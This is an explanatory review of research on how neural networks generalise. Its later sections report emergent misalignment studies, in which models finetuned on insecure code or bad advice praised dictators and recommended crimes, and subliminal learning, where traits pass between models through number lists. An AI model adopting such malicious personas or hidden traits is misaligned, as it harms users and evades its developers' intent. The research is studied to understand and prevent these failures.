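As the matrices get wider, guess and check gets worse, until it does no better than drawing parameters without looking at the data. Intuitively, this is because the entries in a product of very wide random matrices behave almost like independent random numbers, so fitting some of them gives no information about the rest. Adding more matrices to the product improves guess and check until it is perfect, though the team proved this only for a linear model with normalised parameters. Gradient descent did well at every width and depth in the team's experiments, so it is essential in wide models of this kind.

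### Many copies of a small solution

Madhow and Wang prove a guarantee for guess and check in networks closer to those that people use. They consider a network with *D* layers of *W* units each, and suppose that a much smaller network, with *d* layers of *w* units, could compute the correct answers. Their result is that random parameters that fit *n* examples give a wrong answer on at most a share of new inputs of order

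wdWD / n

apart from logarithmic factors. A network with 10 layers of 1,000 units has about 10 million parameters. If 3 layers of 10 units are enough for the task, wdWD is only 300,000.

The large network contains very many copies of the small one. In each layer of a copy, *w* units perform the small network's computation. The units use a function called ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero, so a strongly negative constant can switch off the remaining units. A unit that is off sends nothing to the next layer, so the parameters on its outgoing connections can have any value. Only the connections that leave the *w* working units matter, which in the example are 10,000 of the million connections between two layers.

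The guarantee follows from comparing how many parameter settings produce a copy with how many produce a bad network that still fits the data. For the network to be a copy, about wWD parameters must each lie in a narrow range. If that range is a fraction 1/*q* of what is allowed, copies make up about *q*^(−wWD) of all parameter settings. A network that is wrong on a share ε of inputs fits all *n* examples with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). Copies therefore outnumber the bad networks that fit once εn is larger than wWD ln *q*. In a deeper network small deviations can grow from layer to layer, so the range has to be narrower and ln *q* grows in proportion to *d*, which gives the formula.

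This argument is closely related to the guarantee based on description length. If many parameter settings produce the same function, guessing settings at random will find that function often. The negative logarithm of the probability of finding it in one guess takes the place of the description length *K*.

The theorem has strict assumptions. The inputs are independent draws from one source, and every label is correct. A small network must closely match the correct answers on every possible input, not just on the training data. Each parameter has to lie within a fixed range, and the method picks uniformly at random from all the parameter settings that fit the training data, which nobody could do for a network of realistic size. Assuming that the small network exists is an assumption about the data, of the kind that Sterkenburg and colleagues say an explanation needs.

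Madhow and Wang also give a guarantee for data with wrong labels, but it is much weaker. If a fixed share of the labels is wrong, the limit on the error is of order *W*, the width of the network's layers, times that share. In a network with layers of 1,000 units, one wrong label in 1,000 is enough to make the limit useless.

Madhow and Wang's guarantee weakens as the large network gets wider, in the same direction as Alexander and colleagues' result, but it does not fall to chance level if *n* grows at the same rate as *W*. The two theorems also cover different networks. Alexander and colleagues' applies to activation functions such as tanh, which treat positive and negative numbers symmetrically, whereas Madhow and Wang's relies on ReLU to switch units off.

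The architecture can therefore produce much of the preference for simple solutions without gradient descent, though not in every network. Gradient descent may add a preference of its own, and it is the only practical way to find a solution. It can also reach a solution that memorises the training data before finding one that generalises, as in grokking.

### The same source

All these guarantees concern new examples from the same source as the training data. In the proof based on description length, Hoeffding's inequality applies only because the training and new examples are independent draws from one distribution. The argument about copies depends on the same condition for its calculation of how likely a bad network is to fit the data.

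Because of this restriction, a tight guarantee for ordinary photographs could hold for all 50 image classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues trained and still not help us predict which of them can recognise a heavily pixelated image.

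## How well do models handle problems unlike their training data?

Guarantees for new examples from the same source no longer apply once the source changes, and it can change in several ways. Suppose a network has learned to add and subtract numbers of up to five digits. It could then face:

- longer inputs, such as sums of ten-digit numbers;
- new combinations of known parts, such as 52 + 17 − 8, if no training problem contained both signs;
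- a changed surface form, such as "fifty-two plus seventeen";
- new rules, such as addition in base 8, where 5 + 4 = 11.

A model can handle one kind of unfamiliar problem and fail at another, so a single score for out-of-distribution generalisation would hide such differences. Researchers also have to know that a problem is new to the model, which is hard when the training data come from much of the web.

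### Is the test really new?

CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match pictures with captions, is good at recognising sketches. The usual test, ImageNet-Sketch, contains drawings of the same kinds of objects as the photographs in ImageNet. These drawings are out-of-distribution for a network trained only on those photographs, but probably not for CLIP, because versions of CLIP learn from hundreds of millions of images from the web, where drawings are common.

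Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, searched LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, for near-copies of the test sketches. They found near-copies of 3.1 per cent of the sketches, compared with 0.04 per cent in ImageNet. CLIP recognised up to 69 per cent of the sketches that had a near-copy in its training data, but only 35 per cent of those with no similar image there.

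The team then retrained CLIP without the close matches. For each sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet and discarded every web image that resembled the sketch more closely than that image did. This removed 8.3 million of 201 million images, and accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2 to 44.8 per cent. A network trained on ImageNet alone, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would be expected to score about 14 per cent on the sketches. Close matches therefore explain only about 5 points of CLIP's 36-point advantage.

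This doesn't prove that CLIP can recognise drawings without training on any. If the test image was a sketch of a dog, the team removed similar sketches of dogs but left sketches of other animals. A stricter test would remove every drawing, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues could not say exactly which images count as drawings. Tattoos might, or a photograph of an object with a small drawing on it. Many researchers avoid this problem by inventing artificial tasks, so that they know everything in the training data.

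### New combinations of known words

In the 1980s, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks lack the human ability to use a newly learned word in new combinations. A person who learns the word "skip" can immediately understand "skip backwards" or "skip around a cone twice". The SCAN test checks for this ability by having a network translate commands into actions. In one version, the training data contain "jump" only on its own, and the test includes commands like "jump around right twice and walk thrice". An ordinary transformer got 99.3 per cent of these wrong.

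Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, reduced the error to 0.2 per cent with nearly the same architecture. They kept changing the meanings of words during training, so the network had to work out each meaning from examples in its input.

In their main experiment, they trained a transformer with 1.4 million parameters on 100,000 short lessons, each in a different invented language. They then gave the network and 25 people the same new language to learn from 14 examples. In this language, "dax" means a red circle and "lug" a blue one. "Fep" means that the circle before it appears three times, and "kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after. "Dax fep kiki lug" therefore means blue, red, red, red.

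People gave exactly the right answer 80.7 per cent of the time, and the network 82.4 per cent. The scores are close partly because Lake and Baroni put typical human mistakes into the training answers at about the rate people make them. The best of ten training runs got everything right when the network always gave its most likely answer, which is stronger evidence of systematic skill.

The network got every answer wrong on the part of SCAN that requires longer outputs and on new sentence structures in a similar test called COGS. Lake and Baroni explain that their method works when a new lesson resembles the training lessons, even if its specific instructions are new. The network had practised combining unfamiliar words, but not handling unfamiliar kinds of sentence.

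### Does writing out the steps help?

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested whether writing out intermediate steps helps a model with new combinations of operations. They trained models from scratch to perform two operations on strings of letters. Rotation moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet, so ABCD becomes NOPQ. Shifting moves the first letter to the end, so ABCD becomes BCDA. Each problem applied two operations in a row, and the model wrote down the intermediate string before the answer.

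The models got every problem right when the test used combinations from the training data. When the team left one combination out of training, such as rotating twice, accuracy on it was 0.01 per cent. The models always got the intermediate string right, but then tended to continue as in a familiar combination. Given ABCD, for example, a model might correctly write NOPQ but then shift it to OPQN instead of rotating it back to ABCD.

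In another test, models trained only on rotation followed by shifting were asked to shift first and then rotate. They got every answer right but every intermediate string wrong. The order doesn't affect the result, so a model could follow the familiar order and still reach the correct answer. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a model followed the instructions. Models can also produce correct steps and still get the answer wrong.

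Zhao and Tan conclude that apparent reasoning can be a "mirage" produced by patterns in the training data. That fairly describes their models, but the models had seen at most three of the four possible combinations of operations. Training on so few combinations does little to make a model learn a general rule for combining operations. Lake and Baroni's network learned such a rule from 100,000 different grammars, and the transformers that Raventós and colleagues trained on regression solved new tasks only after seeing thousands of others. Zhao and Tan's models also learned the missing combination quickly when it made up just 0.015 per cent of the data, which suggests that they had already learned most of what it required.

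The team saw similar failures after it further trained two existing language models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. This makes the result more relevant to practice, although the narrow training may have taught those models a narrow habit.

Zhao, Tan and colleagues also offer a theorem. For error rates, it has the form

test error ≤ training error + 2Δ + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where Δ measures how much the test distribution differs from the training distribution, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. If every test string is longer than every training string, Δ is 1 and the formula allows any error at all. It therefore can't tell us whether a model will fail.

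The formula also omits the usual correction for choosing the network based on the training data. With 50,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and no change of distribution, it limits the gap between test and training error to about half a percentage point. The gap was far larger for the networks Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels.

Older studies also found that small changes in wording could affect how well full-sized language models performed. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), cited by Zhao and Tan's team, reported that irrelevant phrases in mathematics problems could greatly lower the scores of the leading models of the time. Those models are now several generations old, so the finding may not hold for current ones.

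### Longer problems

Zhao and Tan's models also failed when the string length changed. After training on four-letter strings, they could not handle strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or remove letters to get back to four. Even with careful tuning, transformers still do not reliably handle inputs much longer than those in training, according to *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026).

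Whether a transformer succeeds on problems unlike its training data depends heavily on the task. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) describes experiments in which transformers could copy strings longer than any in training if no token occurred twice, but failed if tokens repeated. Induction heads may explain the difference. To copy C, A, T, S, a model can find the letter it has just written in the original string and take the next one. In B, A, N, A, N, A, the letter A comes before N twice and then ends the word, so the model also has to keep track of its position, and longer strings include positions that did not occur in training.

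*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) presents a theory of when transformers generalise to inputs longer than those they were trained on. It proves that, under an idealised form of learning, they do so on every task that can be solved by a program in C-RASP, a small programming language. C-RASP programs mainly count the earlier tokens that meet some condition and compare the counts. For example, one program decides whether a text contains more a's than b's by counting both, and it works for texts of any length.

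Results from real training seem to fit the theory well. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) reports that transformers tend to generalise on tasks that have such a program and tend to fail on longer inputs when the task has none. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) adds that the theory explains why transformers keep making occasional errors on a memory task called FlipFlop. The theory helps explain these abilities because it connects success to the form of the computation. However, it is difficult to apply to ordinary language, because nobody knows what program a task such as summarising a contract would need.

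Developers can also break a long problem into short steps that each resemble the training data. *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026) describes Turing Programs, a method from 2024 in which a model repeatedly copies out the current state of a calculation with one small change. The method made transformers much more reliable on longer problems. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), state space models, which read a sequence using a fixed-size memory, learned from examples of external tool use. They then handled longer versions of various tasks perfectly.

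The 2026 work on summarised chain-of-thought applies the same idea to Sudoku. The total length of the reasoning varied by orders of magnitude, but each segment stayed about as long as those in training. The researchers call this much easier than ordinary length generalisation, though the difference may not matter to a user who wants the puzzle solved.

### Facts learned in one direction

A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. Language models often fail to make this inference, as Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Reversal Curse* by training GPT-3 further on invented facts, with 30 paraphrases of each. Some of the training sentences put the description before the name, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". When asked who fitted one of these descriptions, the model gave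 the right name 96.7 per cent of the time. When the training sentences had put the name first, it almost never gave the right name, and the correct name was no more probable than a random one.

Word order matters because of how the loss works. When a sentence starts with a name and then describes it, training raises the probability of the description given the name, but the loss has no term for the probability of the name given the description. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) cautions that swapping the two halves of a sentence doesn't always give a valid fact, though it does for a composer and a composition.

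Models can make the same inference if the fact is in the prompt. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) finds that models handle reversals and syllogisms better when the information is in the prompt than when they are finetuned on it. A model can therefore have a general procedure for reversing a statement and still not apply it to facts stored in its parameters.

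Different training can partly repair the failure. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing the training data raised a billion-parameter model's success from near zero to 50 per cent. Another method hides words in a sentence and trains the model to restore them, so that it sometimes has to predict the name from the description. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way got 45 per cent of reversals right on invented celebrities like those in the original study, but none when the name was never hidden in training.

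Coda-Forno and colleagues then examined the models' internal vectors to see whether a fact and its reverse now shared a representation. The two were far apart, and a simple classifier could not tell whether the step between two vectors led from a fact to its reverse or to some other fact. The researchers conclude that the models had probably stored each direction separately. They tested only linear relations, so a more complicated link is possible. If they are right, the better scores come from storing each fact a second time, in reverse, rather than from learning a general rule of reversal.

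### Facts that no document states

In other experiments, models drew conclusions from training data that were much less direct than a reversal. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 further on distances between known cities and five hidden cities, which were given labels such as "City 50337". There were about 5,000 examples for each hidden city. One of them was Paris, but no training example said so, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away from it.

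When asked which city a label stood for, with no distances in the prompt and no written reasoning, the models answered correctly 56 per cent of the time. They could also pick out a typical food from the hidden city's country. But they were worse at estimating distances to places near a hidden city such as Paris, probably because training had not included distances that short.

Treutlein and colleagues got similar results with hidden mathematical functions. Trained only on pairs of inputs and outputs, GPT-3.5 could often write a definition of the function, such as *x* + 14, and find an input from an output. Finding the input looks like an exception to the reversal curse. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the models could already invert simple functions, whereas no such rule links an invented composer to an invented title.

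In another task, models had to infer how biased a coin was from many training examples that each gave the result of one toss. Distinguishing a 70 per cent chance of heads from an 80 per cent chance with reasonable confidence takes at least 122 tosses. The researchers could use the models' probabilities to tell the two cases apart for 22 of 24 trained copies of GPT-3.5 and all eight of GPT-4, though the models' direct answers were often wrong.

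Unlike the reversal studies, this one found that further training worked better than putting the examples in the prompt. But the prompt held at most 200 examples, and the researchers did not let the models write out their reasoning. They had also chosen tasks to show what training could do. Together, the studies show that neither method is always better. Performance was also unreliable. When each training run mixed two unnamed functions, the models identified them more often than chance but still usually failed.

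### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Kepler described planets' orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applies to falling objects and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn the law behind them. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. On new systems, its predictions accounted for over 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions.

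The team then trained this network further to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. A network that had already found this law should need few examples, but this network's predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas to fit these predictions found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force depend on cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not involve distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave the correct law every time.

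Vafa and colleagues infer that the network behaved as if it had a separate law for each sample. The evidence that it lacked Newton's law is stronger than the evidence that it had any other law, because a search for formulas will produce odd and inconsistent ones whenever the network's predictions are inaccurate.

In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues traced part of the failure to the form of the input. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens with unrelated starting vectors, so it had to learn which tokens stood for neighbouring places. The researchers used ordinary numbers instead and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. They also varied how many past positions the network received.

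Newton's law needs only two. If **r** is a planet's position relative to the sun, *r* its distance, and *M* the sun's mass, then over a short time Δt

next **r** ≈ 2**r** − previous **r** − GM(Δt)²**r**/r³

A planet in a circular orbit with GM = 1 and a radius of 1 is at (1, 0), and one time step of 0.2 earlier it was at (0.9801, −0.1987). The formula gives its next position as (0.9799, 0.1987), and the true position is (0.9801, 0.1987).

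When the network was given two past positions, its internal activity represented the force almost perfectly. With 100, it represented the size and shape of the ellipse more accurately than the force, and its predictions were better. Failing to find Newton's law therefore did not hurt the network's performance on its training task, because extending an ellipse works well for every orbit in the data. That method would not work for a spacecraft that fires its engine. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a network that represents forces could cope with radically new situations. Their search for the force inside the network is also a weaker test than Vafa's of whether the network would use it in a new task.

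### Recent results in mathematics

The artificial tasks show what particular training data teach a small network, but they don't set a limit on what large models can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. The model has also helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

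An open problem is a better test of novelty than an exam question, because there is no published solution for the model to recall. But solving one doesn't show how far the model went beyond known methods, since a new proof can consist entirely of familiar techniques, as many proofs by human mathematicians do. To judge how much is new, experts have to compare the proof with earlier work, including work in neighbouring fields and unpublished drafts that may have reached the model. They also need to know which ideas came from the people who worked with the model.

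A solved problem also provides different evidence from a test score. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a proof on each independent attempt, it has a 99.3 per cent chance of finding at least one in 5,000 attempts, and a reliable checker can then pick it out. The proof is still valid, but it shows that the model can find a solution, not that it usually will. In the experiments on reversal and chain-of-thought, by contrast, every failure lowered the score.

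### Recombination or general procedures?

One interpretation of this evidence is that models succeed by recombining pieces of their training data, and fail when those pieces don't fit the problem. The models that followed a familiar sequence of operations support this interpretation, as do those that apparently stored a fact and its reverse separately. The other interpretation is that training produces general procedures that work far beyond the examples. Lake and Baroni's network, which could learn a new language from 14 examples, and the transformers that count correctly at any length fit this interpretation better.

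The two readings overlap. Long addition is a general procedure, but it works by repeating a few familiar operations on single digits. Lake and Baroni's network had a general way to combine words but no general way to handle unfamiliar sentence structures. Asking how wide a range of problems a model's procedure covers is therefore more useful than asking whether it has one.

Failure on long problems does not by itself show whether a model has a general procedure or depends on familiar sequences. Even a model that gets 99.9 per cent of steps right will finish only 37 per cent of 1,000-step problems without a mistake if its errors are independent. A model with a general procedure should have about the same error rate per step as problems get longer, while the errors of one that depends on familiar sequences should cluster where the problem departs from them, as they did when Zhao and Tan left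 out one combination.

Researchers can also look for a general procedure inside the network. Nanda and colleagues worked out a transformer's algorithm for adding numbers and showed that it used rotation. If researchers found that one mechanism produced the answers to both familiar and new problems, and that removing it reduced accuracy equally on both, that would be strong evidence for a general procedure.

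The most direct test for large models would be to remove every text that uses or describes a particular proof technique from the training data, retrain the model, and give it problems that need the technique. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did something similar when they retrained CLIP without close matches to the test images. A model that reinvented the technique would have done more than recombine published examples of it. The experiment would be expensive, and, as with the sketches, it would be hard to find everything that should be removed, because mathematicians often use a technique under another name or as an unstated step in a longer argument.

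## Why does narrow training change behaviour in unrelated areas?

When GPT-3.5 identified "City 50337" as Paris, its training data supported the conclusion. Finetuning (further training on a small dataset) can also change a model in ways that the data do not seem to support.

### Insecure code and harmful advice

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests whose answers contained security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment* in a paper later published in *Nature*. "Emergent" here refers to the unexpected spread of bad behaviour, not to a difference between small and large models.

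Most of the model's answers were still harmless. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) counts 20 per cent of answers as misaligned on eight questions the team had selected, and 6 per cent on 48 questions it had fixed in advance.

In a control experiment, the training answers contained the same flawed code, but the requests asked for it as material for a security course. The harmful answers to other questions largely disappeared. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that secure code did not cause them either. The flawed code alone therefore can't explain the change. The implied intention was different, since showing a flaw to a class isn't bad behaviour, unlike slipping one into someone's software.

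In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect with wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and mathematics. After finetuning on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Mild misalignment appeared when only 25 per cent of the health advice was wrong, though for code the figure was 75 per cent.

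### Why a general change can be easier

Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to what the model learned in pretraining. The pretraining text includes the words of swindlers, villains and sarcastic commentators, and to predict this text well, the model needs some representation of these characters, or *personas*. Finetuning on bad car advice could teach the model only to give bad advice about cars. It could also strengthen a malicious persona that the model can already represent, which would make both the bad car advice and other bad behaviour more likely.

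A toy model shows why gradient descent might favour the persona. Let the score of a harmful answer about cars be 3*t* + *c*, where *t* is the strength of a general trait and *c* is the strength of a narrow rule that affects only answers about cars. The factor of 3 reflects the trait's already strong influence on the model's answers. The slope of the score is 3 for *t* and 1 for *c*, so a gradient step that raises *c* by 0.1 raises *t* by 0.3. The score rises by 0.9 through the trait and by 0.1 through the narrow rule. The score of a harmful answer about money, 3*t* + *m*, where *m* affects only answers about money, also rises by 0.9, although no training example mentioned money.

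This account also fits the control experiment. A helpful persona would give flawed code to a teacher who asked for it, so training on such examples should do little to strengthen a malicious persona.

Wang's team found further support in reinforcement learning, where rewarding bad answers in one subject also produced broad misalignment. A reward is a single number and contains much less information than a written example, so the team infers that the general trait is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

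### Finding the trait inside the model

Wang and colleagues looked for such a trait using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the vector at one layer as a sum of a few *features* chosen from a dictionary of 2.1 million, each with its own direction. They compared the features' average strength before and after finetuning, picked 1,000 that had become stronger, and tested them by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's vectors.

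One feature responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the team called it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the finetuned models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four openly released models. Steering with a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, compared with at most 35 per cent after finetuning. Randomly chosen features caused almost no misalignment.

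Different training data can also change a model in similar ways. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues extracted a "misalignment direction" from each of several models finetuned separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips, and found that the directions were very similar. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared attention heads in three such copies of a 3-billion-parameter model. Three heads were among the five most important in every copy. In a test with only nine questions, replacing the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those from the original model cut misaligned answers from 51 to 13 per cent for the financial copy and from 39 to 23 per cent for the medical one.

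Nadaf tested more directly whether the trait exists before finetuning. Nadaf ran the same answers through a 14-billion-parameter model twice before finetuning it, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as careful. The differences between the resulting vectors gave a small set of persona directions. Removing these directions from the model's vectors throughout finetuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5 per cent. Adding the persona directions to the model without finetuning it made as many as 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned.

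This is strong evidence that finetuning used something already in that model. It is weaker evidence that the narrow change can be separated from the general one, because the model also failed to learn the bad advice in its training data, so the intervention may have removed its ability to play any bad character.

### More than one trait

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the original model's internal vectors to measure how far each test question lay from the finetuning data. After finetuning, answers to more distant questions were less harmful, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that the team instructed to be evil, without finetuning, showed no consistent pattern. A single all-purpose "evil" trait would therefore be too simple an explanation for the finetuned models'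 behaviour.

The format of the data also mattered. Rewriting the examples in another format without changing their content, such as turning medical advice into code, cut misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average. In one model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical), but those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5 to 15.3 per cent.

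These results are evidence against a single universal misalignment direction, but they are consistent with the idea that finetuning strengthens traits learned in pretraining. Wang's team had found ten features that strongly affected misalignment, several of them related to sarcasm, and different datasets strengthened different features. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that finetuning may also damage a model's ability to keep its personas distinct.

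Researchers do not yet know which properties of the data cause the change. Vetter and colleagues collected web pages about villains and domination that strongly activated the persona features. Finetuning on these pages did not reliably cause misalignment, but finetuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. Superficial properties of the data can also mislead researchers. Wang and colleagues reversed the misalignment with about 120 examples of secure code, which suggests that a small change is enough to undo it. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) traced a similarly fast recovery in other models largely to differences in the length of the training answers.

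### A preference hidden in numbers

In *subliminal learning*, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, the training data have no visible connection to what the model learns, whereas a reader can see that insecure code is bad. The researchers instructed one copy of a model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then finetuned another copy, the student, on these lists without giving it the instruction. The student came to prefer owls too.

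*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers remove every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. In one of the paper's experiments, a student model mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers to questions about animals, compared with 8.9 per cent before finetuning. More worrying traits can pass between models in the same way. The news article *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (Hughes, 2026) reports that models picked up violent tendencies from data that contained no mention of violence.

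The transfer works mainly when the teacher and the student started from the same parameters, so the explanation probably lies in the relation between the two networks. If the numbers contained a coded message about owls, any capable model should be able to learn it.

### Why one step moves the student towards the teacher

Suppose both networks start with the same parameters, and the teacher's training then changes its parameters by a small amount **d**. For some input, let **J** be the slopes of the output with respect to the parameters. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about **J**·**d**. If the student's loss is half the square of this difference, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes its parameters by

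**step** = η(**J**·**d**)**J**

To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, take the dot product with the teacher's change:

**step**·**d** = η(**J**·**d**)²

Because a square is never negative, a small enough step brings the student's parameters closer to the teacher's for any input, unless the student's and teacher's outputs are the same.

For example, let **d** = (3, 1), **J** = (1, 2) and η = 0.1. The outputs differ by 5, so the step is (0.5, 1). The distance between the student's and the teacher's parameters falls from 3.16 to 2.5.

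The student can move closer to the teacher overall while a particular trait changes in the opposite direction. For example, if a trait's strength were the first parameter minus the second, the teacher would have gained 2 and the student would have lost 0.5. But if the teacher's change was one gradient step that strengthened a trait, then **d** points in the direction in which that trait grows fastest, and a positive dot product means that the trait also grows in the student.

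The argument covers only a small step near a shared starting point. If the student starts from different random parameters, the same parameter may have a different role in each network, and one network's slopes no longer describe the other. The proof also does not guarantee that later steps go in the same direction, as *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out.

In practice, subliminal learning can still work over many training steps. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of the experiment in which the teacher learns to recognise handwritten digits. The teacher also has extra outputs that its training ignores but that depend on the same inner layers. The student learns to match these extra outputs using only random noise as input. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), such students recognised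 55 per cent of real digits on average, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. On 78 per cent of steps, the gradient for matching the extra outputs also pointed slightly towards better digit recognition, and these small overlaps added up over training.

### How the preference passes between language models

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, give a more specific explanation for language models. They found that an instruction such as "You love cats" has nearly the same effect on the teacher as adding one fixed vector to its internal activity. This vector makes the teacher more likely to mention cats and also slightly changes which numbers it produces. The student can learn to imitate those numbers by learning a similar vector, which also gives it the preference for cats.

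When Blank and colleagues reset the student's activity along this vector to its original level, more than half of the preference disappeared. Preferences for animals whose vectors had no effect when added directly did not pass to the student, as the explanation predicts. The explanation also accounts for why the models have to match, since the vectors' side effects on numbers differ between models. Vectors from an Olmo model made predictions of a Qwen model's numbers worse.

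The effect is fragile in openly released language models. Nief's team used LoRA, a common method that leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. The preference was strongest with an intermediate number of additional parameters, and disappeared when the team trained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction given before a conversation. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers with the system prompt used in finetuning, and in 12.9 per cent without it. The basic effect does not require LoRA, since the digit experiment does not use it, but transfer between language models seems to require particular conditions.

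### What a dataset teaches depends on the model

Training on the same list of numbers can make one model prefer owls and have no such effect on another. Checking the list for references to owls would not reveal this, so assessing what a model will learn from a dataset requires considering that model's parameters. In the digit experiment, the transfer required the same random starting parameters as well as the same architecture.

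*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) shows that earlier training also matters. The researchers finetuned models on bad behaviour under an instruction to play a certain role, such as "Competitor". In some runs, they first trained the model, while in that role, to respond to ordinary web text as it would by default. The bad behaviour then spread much further beyond the role, even though the finetuning data for it were the same. For cheating on tasks, a measure of how far the behaviour stayed within the role fell from 34.6 to 2.0 points.

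Results that depend on the model can still be predictable. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) compared how often finetuned models showed a behaviour inside and outside the subject of their training. After a standard statistical transformation, the two rates lay close to a straight line, which was the same for models of different sizes from the Qwen and Llama families. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line, so when these changes reduced unwanted behaviour elsewhere, it was mainly because the model had learned less of the intended behaviour. Finetuning only the later layers gave a flatter line for unsafe behaviour, meaning that it spread less to other subjects for the same amount of learning.

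### Explaining the difference between two versions

If the effect of training depends on the model's earlier state, studying only the finished model cannot show what training changed. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* that researchers should explain the difference in behaviour between two versions of a model. In their example, a medical chatbot recommends urgent care in 90 per cent of emergencies before an update and 20 per cent afterwards. An analysis of the new version might show that it gives weight to words such as "mild", but the old version may have done so too.

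Any finetuning changes many features inside a model that have nothing to do with its new behaviour, so listing the differences between the original and finetuned models isn't enough to explain that behaviour. Ciaperoni and colleagues want researchers to test both models on the same prompts, use a control to rule out changes that any finetuning would cause, and check that altering the proposed cause alters the behaviour. Vetter's team did much of this by comparing models finetuned on harmful advice with models finetuned on good advice from the same field, and then steering the features that differed.

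A full explanation of the insecure-code result must also show why the same code had little effect when the request was for teaching material. Nadaf found that the first training step on the insecure version favoured harmful answers slightly more than the first step on the teaching version. But after 375 steps, models trained on the teaching version gave harmful answers 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time, compared with 1.8 to 5.2 per cent for models trained on the insecure version. In this smaller model, the persona directions could produce or prevent misalignment, but the teaching version, Betley's control, did not have its original effect.

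## Do reinforcement learning and longer reasoning create new abilities?

In the experiments on insecure code and lists of numbers, models learned from text that someone had prepared beforehand. In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, a model learns from its own attempts at a problem:

1. The model writes several different solutions.
2. A program checks them, by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running tests on a piece of code. A correct solution earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0.
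3. Gradient descent makes solutions that earned more than the group's average more probable, and the others less probable.
4. The updated model goes on to new problems.

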